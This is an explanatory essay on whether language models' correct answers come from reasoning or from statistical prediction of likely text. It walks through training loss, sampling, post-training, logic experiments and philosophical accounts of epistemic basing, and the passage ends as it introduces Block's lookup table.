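# Reasoning or a statistical bet: how to explain the sound outputs of language models

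## What a text predictor does and what is in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its answers to questions are often right, but researchers disagree about why. A pair of riddles illustrates the disagreement.

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to introduce an experiment in which language models, with their extended reasoning mode off, did well on popular riddles and much worse on copies without the trick. Most of the wrong answers supplied a trick anyway. For the cowboy who leaves on Monday, that would mean answering that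 his horse is called Friday.

If the models had seen only the original riddles, their answers would have revealed little about how they reached them. A solver who thinks the puzzle through gives the horse as the answer, and so does a program that repeats what usually follows those words on the internet. A correct output shows that a system can produce the answer but not how it does so, a general point that Fascendini and colleagues take from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research.

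### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. The model answers questions the same way. After "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:" the most likely next token is "Charles", and after that, "Darwin".

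The probabilities come from training, whose first and largest stage is pretraining. At each position in a training text, the program compares the model's prediction with the token that really comes next. The penalty for a text of T predictions is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁ … wₜ)

Here p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁ … wₜ) is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. If the next token is "all", the loss at that position is −log 0.44, which is 0.82 in natural logarithms. If it is "that", the loss is −log 0.08, or 2.53. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over the whole body of text.

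The loss measures how closely the model's predictions match the training text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose that 100 training pages contain "7 × 8 =", that 90 of them continue with 56 and 10 with 54, and that nothing else on the pages distinguishes the two groups. The average loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when the model gives 56 a probability of 0.9 and 54 a probability of 0.1. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.99 would have a higher loss, about 0.47. The formula also places no condition on how the model reaches its probabilities, which is the subject of much of the dispute. Recalling a stored pair of numbers and carrying out a multiplication have the same loss whenever they lead to the same prediction.

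Once the model has its probabilities, the program still has to choose a token. Most systems draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. If uᵢ is the model's score for token i and τ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

This function is the softmax. At τ = 1 it returns the probabilities as the model learned them. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the program picks the most likely token every time. In the multiplication example above, a temperature of 0.5 cuts wrong answers from 10 in 100 to about 1 in 100. If most of the pages had contained the error, the same setting would have made the error nearly certain.

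The mode of a distribution is its most probable output. Choosing the likeliest token at each step does not always produce the mode among whole answers, because a likely first token can have only unlikely continuations. It also produces dull, repetitive prose. Sampling at τ = 1 selects too many odd, unlikely tokens, so developers usually choose settings between these two extremes.

### From base model to reasoning model

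A model trained only to predict text is called a base model, and it makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, reproduce two examples from early work with OpenAI's GPT models in which the model continued the prompt plausibly but didn't follow the instruction. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued the sentence in English, adding that the dog crossed the road.

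Cleaner training text would not fully fix this. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks print wrong answers on purpose so students can learn from them. A base model given a multiple-choice question followed by "Answer:" may therefore continue with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong. That is a faultless continuation of a textbook, but a marking script that checks only the first letter would record it as a failure of reasoning.

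Developers turn base models into assistants through further training, called post-training. In instruction tuning, the model still predicts tokens with the same loss, but the texts are instructions paired with good responses, and only the response counts towards the loss. A special marker, which probably did not appear in pretraining, shows where the response begins. Because the text after the marker is always meant to be a successful response, the likely continuation comes much closer to the correct answer. Preference tuning then trains the model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

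Reasoning models get one more kind of training, usually reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and they write out long intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. For the cowboy, the chain might run "one day after Friday is Saturday, two is Sunday, three is Monday". These steps affect the answer because every token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. Once it has written "two is Sunday", the remaining step is easy. Ordinary instruction-tuned models can also write out such steps if the user asks.

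But the chain of thought is also predicted text. Fascendini and colleagues observe that worked solutions to riddles circulate along with the riddles, which makes it harder to tell whether a model is reasoning or has memorised what reasoning looks like. A tidy set of steps, like a bare answer, may be either reasoned or memorised.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built all these kinds of model from a single base. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Think" version that writes out its steps before the answer, an "Instruct" version that answers directly, and an "RL-Zero" version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Because the institute published the training data and the intermediate versions, other researchers can compare a model before and after each training stage, as *Represented but misread* (2026) does with this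 family and several others.

*Olmo 3* also shows that "base model" is a loose label. In the later part of pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues mixed in instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Chan and colleagues grant that the boundary is fuzzy, but they reply that developers select post-training data for success, whereas nobody tries to remove every fallacy from trillions of tokens of web text. That seems fair, though it leaves open how much of a finished model's ability was already present in the base model. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, from an online textbook on post-training, attributes knowledge and broad capabilities to pretraining, the question-and-answer format to instruction tuning, and better performance on checkable questions to the final reinforcement learning. If that division is roughly right, an explanation of why models give good answers has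 to start with pretraining and also cover post-training.

### Correct, valid, sound, reliable

People praise answers in several ways that are easy to run together.

An answer is *correct* if it is true, regardless of how the model reached it. A schoolchild who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct.

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. "All fish are mammals; trout are fish; so trout are mammals" is valid, but its conclusion is false.

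An output is *sound* if its conclusion is correct and follows from true premises by valid steps. Counting Saturday, Sunday, Monday from a Friday arrival is a sound way to reach Monday. The schoolchild's answer of 1/4 is correct but unsound.

An answer is *reliably produced* if its source generally gets questions of that kind right. For example, if the question is what day comes three days after a given day, a program that counts days is right for any starting day, while a program that always replies "Monday" is right only for Friday.

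Chan and colleagues tested base models on valid and invalid conclusions. They gave the models prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," for which "Sam made dinner" is a valid conclusion. Then they replaced the second sentence with "Sam made dinner." The conclusion "Ann had lunch" is now invalid, because Sam may have made dinner for some other reason. A crude rule about text, which uses no logic, produces both conclusions: find the name that has appeared only once, and repeat it with the words that followed it. Across 13 models and 7,600 prompts of each form, most models usually gave the continuation that the rule predicts, for both the valid and the invalid form.

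So a valid conclusion from one of these models is poor evidence that the model distinguishes valid conclusions from invalid ones. However, the experiment recorded only outputs, so it cannot establish that the models use the crude rule internally. The models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion weights, and Chan and colleagues warn against applying findings about base models to models with post-training.

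Reliability is always relative to a range of questions, and the range that matters here is the one the training data covers. A problem is *in distribution* if the process that generated the training data would produce problems like it fairly often, and *out of distribution* if it would produce them very rarely or never. The original cowboy riddle is in distribution, since many websites print it. A version without the trick is probably out of distribution, but outsiders can seldom check because most developers keep their training data private.

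### The disagreement

Both sides accept that language models often produce sound answers. They disagree about what produces those answers and about whether the success will carry over to unfamiliar problems.

On one view, an answer is a statistical bet. The model outputs the likeliest continuation given its training text, whether or not anything inside it tracks why that continuation is correct. The bets are usually right because correct reasoning is the most common pattern in the text. This explanation is the majority argument. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of altered logic puzzles, leans toward this view, suggesting that models may be "pattern matchers rather than genuine reasoners". On the opposing view, training has given the model inference procedures, which are internal processes that derive the answer from the content of the problem and work across all problems of that kind. The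 model acquired them by learning to predict text, much as a student may learn arithmetic to pass an exam and still be able to do it afterwards.

Chan and colleagues set aside the philosophical debate over what counts as genuine reasoning, and we can do the same here. Experiments can examine whether a process uses the content of a problem, and whether it keeps working when the problem is unusual, without anyone settling what "genuine" means. The answer may also vary by task, since the same model might count days by a general procedure and answer riddles by a statistical bet.

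Calling the bet rational does not resolve the disagreement either. If nearly every riddle-shaped question in the training text has a trick answer, expecting a trick is statistically sound. Fascendini and colleagues reply that this defence does not change their finding, because the models still did not check whether the question they were given called for a trick. Anyone who makes this defence also accepts the first view's main claim, since they are describing a policy that does well on the questions people usually ask, and the question about the cowboy who leaves on Monday is not one of those.

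Whether a model reasons or makes a statistical bet matters most to someone who cannot check the output. A programmer can run the code a model writes, and a failed test exposes a fault however the code was produced. A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together has only the reply and the model's record on other questions. If the model relies on common patterns, a good record on common questions is weak evidence about a rare combination of drugs, and a wrong reply may read as fluently as a right one. The record is much stronger evidence if the model has a procedure that covers the case.

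## The majority argument, premise by premise

Written out in steps, the majority argument looks like this:

1. A language model outputs what is likely given its training text.
2. Most of the text that bears on a typical question is sound.
3. So the model's outputs are mostly sound.
4. Lines 1 and 2 fully explain that soundness.
5. So there is no ground for saying that the model reasons.

Lines 3 and 5 are strictly conclusions, but each can fail separately, so it is convenient to call all five premises.

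In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gives a much simpler example than the cowboy riddle. He imagines prompting a model with the words "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore". On his account, we are really asking the model which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in public text, even though the prompt looks like a request for a deduction. "Socrates is mortal" is a good answer to both questions. Logic textbooks have printed this syllogism so often that a program could complete it without making the deduction.

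### Premise 1: outputs are likely given the training text

For a base model, this premise does little more than describe training. But "likely given the training text" has an obvious meaning only for prompts that occur in that text. If "7 × 8 =" occurs a hundred times, we can count what follows it. A prompt that is not in the text has no such count, yet the model still assigns probabilities to its continuations. Those probabilities depend on how the model extends what it learned to new cases, which the premise does not specify.

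Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, formalizes the premise by treating the model as a Markov kernel. This is a rule κ that uses only the context x to assign a probability distribution κ(· | x) over the next token. Since the context has a maximum length L, the next token depends on at most the last L tokens. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, more bluntly calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, and he estimates that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, was roughly a 3,001-gram model.

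The description is accurate, but it also fits machines that nobody would accuse of mimicry, such as a pocket calculator. Given "12 + 30 =", a calculator assigns a probability of 1 to "42" and 0 to everything else, using only the keys pressed, so it is also a Markov kernel. Højer's more substantial claim is that neither the model's design nor its training objective forces the kernel to follow logic, so any logic in the outputs comes from regularities in the data. He is right that training doesn't guarantee logic, but that doesn't establish what a particular model has learned.

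Post-training makes the premise even harder to defend, though Shanahan thinks it changes little. He argues that a model tuned on human ratings still outputs likely words, but now they are likely words that the raters would approve of. We can picture it as an untuned model whose training text includes a lot of extra text written by the raters. But the same argument works for any training. If reinforcement learning rewards correct proofs, we can always imagine a corpus of correct proofs that would have had the same effect. "Training text" then no longer means what people have written, and the premise becomes true of every trained system. Chan and colleagues also accept that a tuned model still predicts tokens, but they no longer regard its correct answers as a side effect, because the tuning is meant to make correctness part of what the model treats as plausible.

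### Premise 2: most of the relevant text is sound

Textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose, which complicates any defense of this premise that relies on developers selecting good text such as textbooks. Chan and colleagues found such passages in an open training corpus, including a demonstration of a common mistake in supply-and-demand analysis and an incorrect solution to a problem in Bayesian inference. Two extracts don't show how common these passages are, and a textbook normally labels its mistakes, so a predictor can learn where they belong. Deliberate errors therefore don't put sound text in the minority, but they do undermine the assumption that every answer in good text is right.

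Shanahan makes a more cautious claim than premise 2. He writes that published text contains numerous reasoning problems with correct answers, and that the most likely continuation will therefore sometimes be correct. "Numerous" is easy to accept, but whether "most" is true depends heavily on the subject.

Computer code is probably the best case for the premise. Kambhampati notes that the code on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work, is of higher quality than general web text. School arithmetic is probably another good case. The premise fails for astrological text, where the most common pattern is unsound and a faithful predictor would reproduce it. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, remark that a model trained only on such text would give astrologically plausible answers.

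Even where most text is correct, most of it may not contain sound reasoning. A quiz site that gives Canberra as the capital of Australia is right but offers no argument. Such answers could explain why a model gets facts right, but they contain no steps for it to imitate when it writes a proof.

Premise 2 also depends on which pages count as "relevant". Suppose 1,000 web pages discuss a question. 700 are forum posts, of which 600 are wrong, and 300 are textbook pages, of which 290 are right. Only 390 of the 1,000 pages are right. But if a user words the question like a textbook exercise, the pages that resemble the prompt are mostly textbook pages, and 97 percent of those are right. A predictor that picks up on style would then answer correctly even though most of the pages are wrong, and might answer incorrectly if the same question were worded like a forum post. Whether premise 2 holds therefore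 depends on the prompt as well as the corpus, and no single figure for the quality of the web could establish it.

### Premise 3: so the outputs are mostly sound

This step assumes that sound training text leads to sound output. Kambhampati, who researches automated planning at Arizona State University, gives a reason to doubt it. He describes language models as doing "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a record exactly as it was entered, a language model rebuilds a completion word by word, so even a text from its training data may not come back intact. The model mixes and matches, which he thinks explains both its apparent creativity and its fabrications.

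Mixing two sound solutions can produce an unsound one. For example, two numbers add up to 10 and differ by 4, and the problem is to find them. One solution defines x as the smaller number, so 2x + 4 = 10 and x = 3. Another defines x as the larger, so 2x − 4 = 10 and x = 7. A text that starts like the first and continues like the second would give 7 as the smaller number, which is wrong however common each half is. But pooling many writers can also make outputs better than the typical text, much as a vote can be more accurate than a typical voter.

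The case study by Chan and colleagues is designed to show how a process that has nothing to do with validity can also produce a valid output. It explains where the crude rule about names in the previous section comes from. It relies on two circuits, small pieces of a model's internal computation, that earlier researchers had found in language models.

The first circuit completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". It picks out the names in the text, suppresses the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other, "Mary". The second is an induction head, which continues repeated sequences. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, a second "Harry" makes "Potter" more likely.

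Chan and colleagues then imagine a model that consists of these two circuits and nothing else. It receives "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". "Ann" has occurred twice and "Sam" once, so the first circuit outputs "Sam". The induction head finds the earlier "Sam", followed by "made", and copies that word. It copies "dinner" and the full stop in the same way. The result is "Sam made dinner.", a valid conclusion. The same two operations give these results on all six of their examples:

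| First premise | Second premise | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner | Ann did not have lunch | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| Ann had lunch and Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| Ann had lunch if and only if Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | Sam made dinner | Yes |
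| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner | Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | No |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner | Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | No |

Someone who saw only the first four rows might conclude that the imaginary model uses four rules of logic. The last row is invalid because "or" allows both things to have happened. A prompt that is not among the paper's six gives a starker example. From "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam did not make dinner." it follows that Ann did not have lunch, but the two circuits would output "Ann had lunch."

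The previous section's experiment on real base models used the forms in the first and fifth rows. Chan and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and counted an output only if it began with the exact predicted sentence, including the full stop. An answer such as "we cannot say for certain whether Ann had lunch" would not have counted. Even under this strict count, most of the models followed the name rule on both forms.

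The clearest exception was a small model from Google's Gemma 3 family, which usually matched the predicted sentence on the valid form but did so much less often on the invalid one. Chan and colleagues read the outputs of the exceptional models and found no sign that they had spotted the fallacy. The models had garbled the predicted sentence, writing "Sam makes dinner" for "Sam made dinner", or "Ann had dinner" when the meal was lunch. The name rule doesn't explain the Gemma model's gap between the two forms either, because it treats them alike. The cause could be as superficial as the order of the clauses.

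Chan and colleagues conclude that valid conclusions from base models are coincidental byproducts of predicting plausible text. This view is easy to confuse with the majority argument, which holds that outputs are valid because valid reasoning is common in the training data. In the case study, the outputs are valid because the data often repeats names and phrases, and on some logical forms this repetition happens to produce the valid conclusion. This explanation would hold even if most of the reasoning in the training text were bad.

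### Premise 4: nothing further is needed

Whether this premise is plausible depends on what we mean by the commonest pattern. There are at least three possibilities.

It may be the commonest *string*, the exact words that most often follow the prompt. "Socrates is mortal" could come about in this way.

"The majority" may mean the most common *answer*, the one most texts give to a question however they word it. A model could then name the capital of Australia correctly even if the user's exact sentence had never appeared anywhere.

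Or it may be the commonest *procedure*, the method by which texts usually get from a question of that kind to its answer.

Addition distinguishes the three. There are 9 × 10¹⁹ numbers with exactly twenty digits, so there are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of them. Shanahan put the training text of the large models of 2022 at hundreds of terabytes. Even if it were 1,000 terabytes, or 10¹⁵ characters, and every character were a complete sum of two twenty-digit numbers, with no repeats, the text would cover only about one pair in 8 × 10²⁴. If it were a million times larger, to allow for any growth since then, it would cover about one pair in 8 × 10¹⁸.

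If someone picks two such numbers at random and a model adds them correctly, the model has almost certainly neither recalled the string nor chosen the most common answer, because in all likelihood nobody has ever asked for that sum. The count limits the possible explanations for a correct answer, but it does not establish that any given model can add such numbers. That takes a test that excludes models that pass the sum to a calculator program.

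What remains is the procedure. The method taught in school works from right to left. In each column we add the two digits and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, and carry 1 if the result is 10 or more. With aᵢ and bᵢ for the digits in column i and cᵢ for the carry into it, starting from c₁ = 0, the digit to write is

sᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10

and the next carry, cᵢ₊₁, is 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ ≥ 10 and 0 otherwise. The method is certainly common in the training text. But it has no result for a new pair of numbers until something applies it to those digits. To reproduce this pattern on a new case is to carry out the procedure, or some other computation with the same results. Anyone who says that the model "merely follows the commonest pattern" in this sense has told us where the procedure came from. They have not offered an alternative to it.

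However, a model might carry out something less than the full addition procedure. To decide whether a column receives a carry, it might use only the three columns to the right. That is enough unless the two digits in each of those columns add up to 9, which happens about once in a thousand times for random digits. If the model treats those cases as having no carry, it will still get more than 99 in 100 random twenty-digit sums completely right. But it will fail when adding a 4 followed by nineteen 9s to a 5 followed by eighteen 0s and a 1. The correct answer is 1 followed by twenty 0s, because a carry from the last column runs through the whole number. Such a model uses a very good heuristic, which is neither recall of sums nor quite an inference procedure for addition. A high score on random problems would not show whether a model uses this heuristic or the full procedure, but testing it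 on problems with long carries would.

Shanahan rejects the first reading. He points out that a model that cut and pasted fragments of its training text could not solve problems it had never seen, and models sometimes do solve such problems. He gives a prompt with two completed lines, "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", followed by "crick, crack ->". The most likely continuation is "cruck", even if that word never follows those words in the training text. Training text does contain many lists whose lines all follow one scheme, and Shanahan thinks a large enough model could plausibly acquire a mechanism for completing such schemes with some generality. He calls this pattern completion, but it is already a process that works on the content of the prompt. His remaining doubt is whether it preserves truth from one step to the next.

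Kambhampati and his research group tried to find out which kind of pattern a model was using. They gave GPT-4 problems in Blocks World, a standard exercise in planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and about 30 percent of its plans were correct. The group then replaced the names of the objects and actions with obscure ones. The logic of the problems stayed the same, and ordinary planning programs had no trouble with them, but GPT-4's performance collapsed. This is good evidence that GPT-4 depended on familiar wording for this task. The result dates from 2023 and doesn't necessarily apply to arithmetic or to later models.

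Floridi and colleagues defend premise 4 more broadly. They argue that when models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests, they may have been trained on many similar examples and learned patterns that people find unintuitive. They compare this to a student who has seen many worked solutions and can solve a new problem in the same format. This explanation may be true of a given test, but it needs checking each time. If we attribute every success to exposure and treat every failure as a sign that the model cannot reason, no result could count against the premise. Floridi and colleagues also concede a good deal by making the comparison, because a student who solves new problems in a familiar format has learned some method that works within that format. How far that method extends is still an open question.

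### Can a model predict well without working things out?

A well-known reply to premise 4 appeals to the training objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that processes the text from left to right has to factorise "8,633" to predict "89" and "97". If it can't, it has to spread its probability over many candidates, which results in a high loss.

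Much ordinary text is harder to predict than to write. Scientists writing a results section report what their experiment found, whereas a predictor has to guess it. News stories report events that perhaps nobody could have predicted. A careless writer makes errors without trying, but a predictor has to know the writer well enough to anticipate them. So training on text written by people does not mean that the objective rewards only copying them.

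Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave an example in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). A model reads a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the next word. To do so well, Sutskever suggested, it must have understood the story. He described text as a "projection of the world" and argued that a network that predicts text accurately learns some representation of the process that produced it.

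The argument is sound as far as it concerns a perfect predictor. For some texts, counting phrases cannot bring the loss down to its minimum, but some computation about the subject can. Actual models are not perfect predictors, and Yudkowsky concedes that GPT will not succeed with primes of any significant size. In the discussion under his post, one defender agreed with a critic that the minimum of a loss function reveals little about the loss a particular system can reach. The defender replied that the argument was only that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. That is much weaker than the claim that training has produced an inference procedure.

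The reward for solving the murder can be small. Suppose the novel has ten equally plausible suspects and runs to 100,000 tokens. A model that gives each suspect an equal chance has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, on the name. Solving the murder cuts that loss almost to zero, but it lowers the average loss per token by only 0.000023. If the book contains 5,000 commas, raising the probability of each from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the average about forty times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sutskever, because keeping track of who knows what also helps on many earlier pages. Still, training lowers the loss wherever that is easiest, and heuristics are often easy to learn. A model could do better than chance on the culprit just by learning that crime writers like to pick someone the reader has stopped suspecting.

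Sutskever also mentioned a small network that OpenAI trained, before the first GPT model, to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The researchers found a single unit inside it that tracked whether the review was favourable, although they hadn't trained it to do so. Prediction had led the network to represent something about the meaning of the text, as the argument would lead us to expect. But representing that a review is favourable falls far short of deriving a conclusion from premises. According to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), when Sutskever was asked whether GPT-4 could reason, he suggested that the term was hard to define and that the ability might still be to come.

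The reply therefore defeats premise 4 as a general principle, since we cannot conclude from the training objective alone that a model has only surface patterns. It does not provide a specific replacement for the premise.

### Premise 5: no ground for saying that the model reasons

Even if the make-up of the training text explained why a model's answers are usually sound, it would not follow that the model does not reason. That would explain how the model came to be the way it is, but not what it does with a new prompt. If a child learned long division because her teacher rewarded right answers, the rewards explain why she can do it, but she still works through the steps to divide 4,368 by 12.

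Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar point using predictive coding, a theory from neuroscience that the brain organises itself by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. The essay calls this a close but not exact analogue of next-token training. If the theory is right, and if training by prediction ruled out reasoning, people would not reason either. The analogy rebuts one argument that language models cannot reason, though it doesn't show that they do.

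Most critics who reach premise 5 rely on a further standard. For Kambhampati, finding a shortcut that usually gives the right answer is not reasoning unless the solver can establish from first principles that the answer is correct. In 2024 he found no compelling reason to believe that language models reason in the normal sense. By 2026 he had extended his approximate retrieval account to reasoning models. He hypothesized that the text they write before answering makes a useful continuation more likely, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. But he also told Quanta Magazine, for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, that the process was "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching, and this position no longer supports a flat denial that the models reason.

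Højer takes reasoning to mean thinking about something logically and systematically, and says that language models' computations do not fit this definition. He prefers the term "inference", in the statistical sense of drawing a general result from a sample. More usefully, he proposes two ways to measure how logically a model behaves.

The first concerns changes to a prompt that make no logical difference. Such a change should shift the model's predictions by no more than a small amount ε, measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose swapping the two premises about Socrates lowers the probability of the correct next word from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of a single wrong word from 0.1 to 0.4. The distance is 0.3, which is large for a change that should not matter.

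The second concerns rules of logic. For every context x from which a conclusion y follows by a given rule, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ, even when the wording changes. The smaller δ is, the more closely the model follows the rule.

Højer insists that low values of ε and δ would show only that the kernel is stable, not that the model reasons. This follows from his definition of reasoning, so readers who define it differently need not accept his conclusion. A model with ε and δ near zero on problems far from its training text would have the property that matters most to a user, whether or not we call it reasoning.

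The other critics stop short of premise 5 in its general form. Chan and colleagues, whose conclusion covers only base models, apply it to failures as well as successes. If a base model was never trained to draw valid conclusions, its invalid ones don't prove that it reasons badly. Shanahan finds it harder to settle whether models reason than whether they have beliefs, because logic does not depend on subject matter, so a model's lack of contact with the world does not disqualify it. For example, if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, we can conclude that Gilfred is splonky without ever having met a squirgle. Before trusting a language model's arguments, Shanahan would want to find a mechanism inside the model that is faithful to logic.

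## What reasoning would be beyond a good bet

Shanahan would want to find a mechanism inside the model, whereas the majority argument starts from what training rewards. Much of the dispute about reasoning comes from treating these as rival descriptions.

Suppose a television station pays two weather forecasters according to how accurate their forecasts are. One looks up how often it has rained on the same date over the past century. The other runs a simulation of the atmosphere. Both are betting, and the same formula sets their pay, so someone who knows only the formula can't tell which forecaster uses which method.

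"Bet" describes what the training objective rewards and "inference" describes the process that produces an output, so both can be true of one system. If the most likely continuation of a proof is its correct next step, a model might find that continuation by working out the step. Even if we agree that a model only predicts the next token, we still have to ask how it does so.

### What the process would have to be like

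Shanahan takes his standard from theorem provers, programs that derive conclusions by fixed rules of logic. He argues that we can trust their output because the causal structure of the computation mirrors the inferential structure of the problem. Given his example of Gilfred the squirgle, a theorem prover would store "all squirgles are splonky" and "Gilfred is a squirgle" as separate entries, then conclude that Gilfred is splonky by applying a rule that combines such entries whatever the names are. A program that printed "splonky" because the word had appeared earlier would give the same answer, but nothing in its computation would correspond to the argument.

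Memorised steps make Shanahan's standard hard to apply. Someone who multiplies 47 by 68 on paper recalls that 7 × 8 is 56 rather than deriving it. That step involves no inference for the computation to mirror, yet we would still say that she worked out the product. Any procedure, if broken down far enough, reaches steps that are carried out without inference, so the standard only makes sense at a chosen level of detail. For long multiplication the sensible level is digits and columns, and a critic who insisted on a finer one could deny that anybody reasons.

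Philosophers use the term "basing" for the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it (*The Epistemic Basing Relation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have equally strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna believes it because of the evidence, and Barry because he hopes it is true. Similarly, a model that writes out a valid argument and then the right answer may or may not have given that answer because of the argument.

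Something can cause a belief without being the basis for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alvin Plantinga's example of a man who sees Sylvia, gets flustered, drops his tea and scalds his leg. Seeing Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his evidence for it. Something similar could easily happen in a language model. In a question about soup, the word "stove" might make the model more likely to answer "warmer" regardless of where the soup is.

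Keith Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer is closer to a chain of thought. The lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because he read it in the cards. He then finds a complicated argument that establishes the client's innocence, and he recognises that it does, but his emotions are so strong that the argument alone would never have convinced him. Lehrer thinks the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagrees, because the lawyer used the cards to decide. A model might likewise reach an answer by association and also write a good argument for it.

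Philosophers have not agreed on an analysis, but some of their proposals suggest experiments. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes a dispositional account, on which a person bases a belief on a reason roughly if losing the reason would lead the person to revise or drop the belief. With a language model, we can remove or change a premise and see how the conclusion changes. Because of cases like Sylvia's, the conclusion has to change in the way the logic requires, not just change in some way.

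Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that language models lack proper basing. He asked models to speed up programs by adjusting how a compiler translates them into machine instructions, though the models could see little of what determined the speed. Only 41 percent of their explanations matched what happened, but the success rate of their recommendations was 31 percentage points higher. In a second task, tuning the settings used to train other models, 90 percent of the explanations were right but only 60 percent of the actions worked.

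These figures don't establish Chacón Sartori's conclusion. A doctor who prescribes a drug because of a mistaken theory has still based the prescription on that theory, even if the patient recovers for another reason. And a correct diagnosis may not be enough to find a cure. To test whether the recommendations were based on the explanations, he would have needed to change the explanations and see whether the recommendations changed too.

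Chacón Sartori's compiler results are better evidence of luck. In one case, the advice made a program faster, but not by reducing the memory delays mentioned in the explanation. He cites Ernest Sosa's distinction between success through competence and success by luck. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the answer would still be right in similar cases.

This test is harder to apply to mathematics. Someone who answers "4" to every sum gets 2 + 2 right, and 2 + 2 is 4 in every nearby situation. We therefore have to vary the question instead of the fact, and decide which questions count as nearby. The carrying rule from the previous section, which uses only the three columns to the right, gets nearly all random sums right but fails on those with long carries. Whether its successes are lucky depends on whether sums with long carries count as nearby.

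Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that you want a system that can "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not you call that reasoning. This standard works well for arithmetic, where a pocket calculator meets it. It is less helpful when there is no agreed algorithm, as when a scientist has to decide which of two experiments to run. It also doesn't specify how wide a range of problems a system must handle to count as reliable.

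Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes further. He told the magazine that discussing what models can do is more productive than discussing why they can do it. That is reasonable when someone can check each result. But Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who wants "the right answer for the right reason", is also thinking of results that are hard to verify.

### Block's lookup table

If reasoning is a matter of process, even a good test from the outside may not detect it. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that raises this doubt in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

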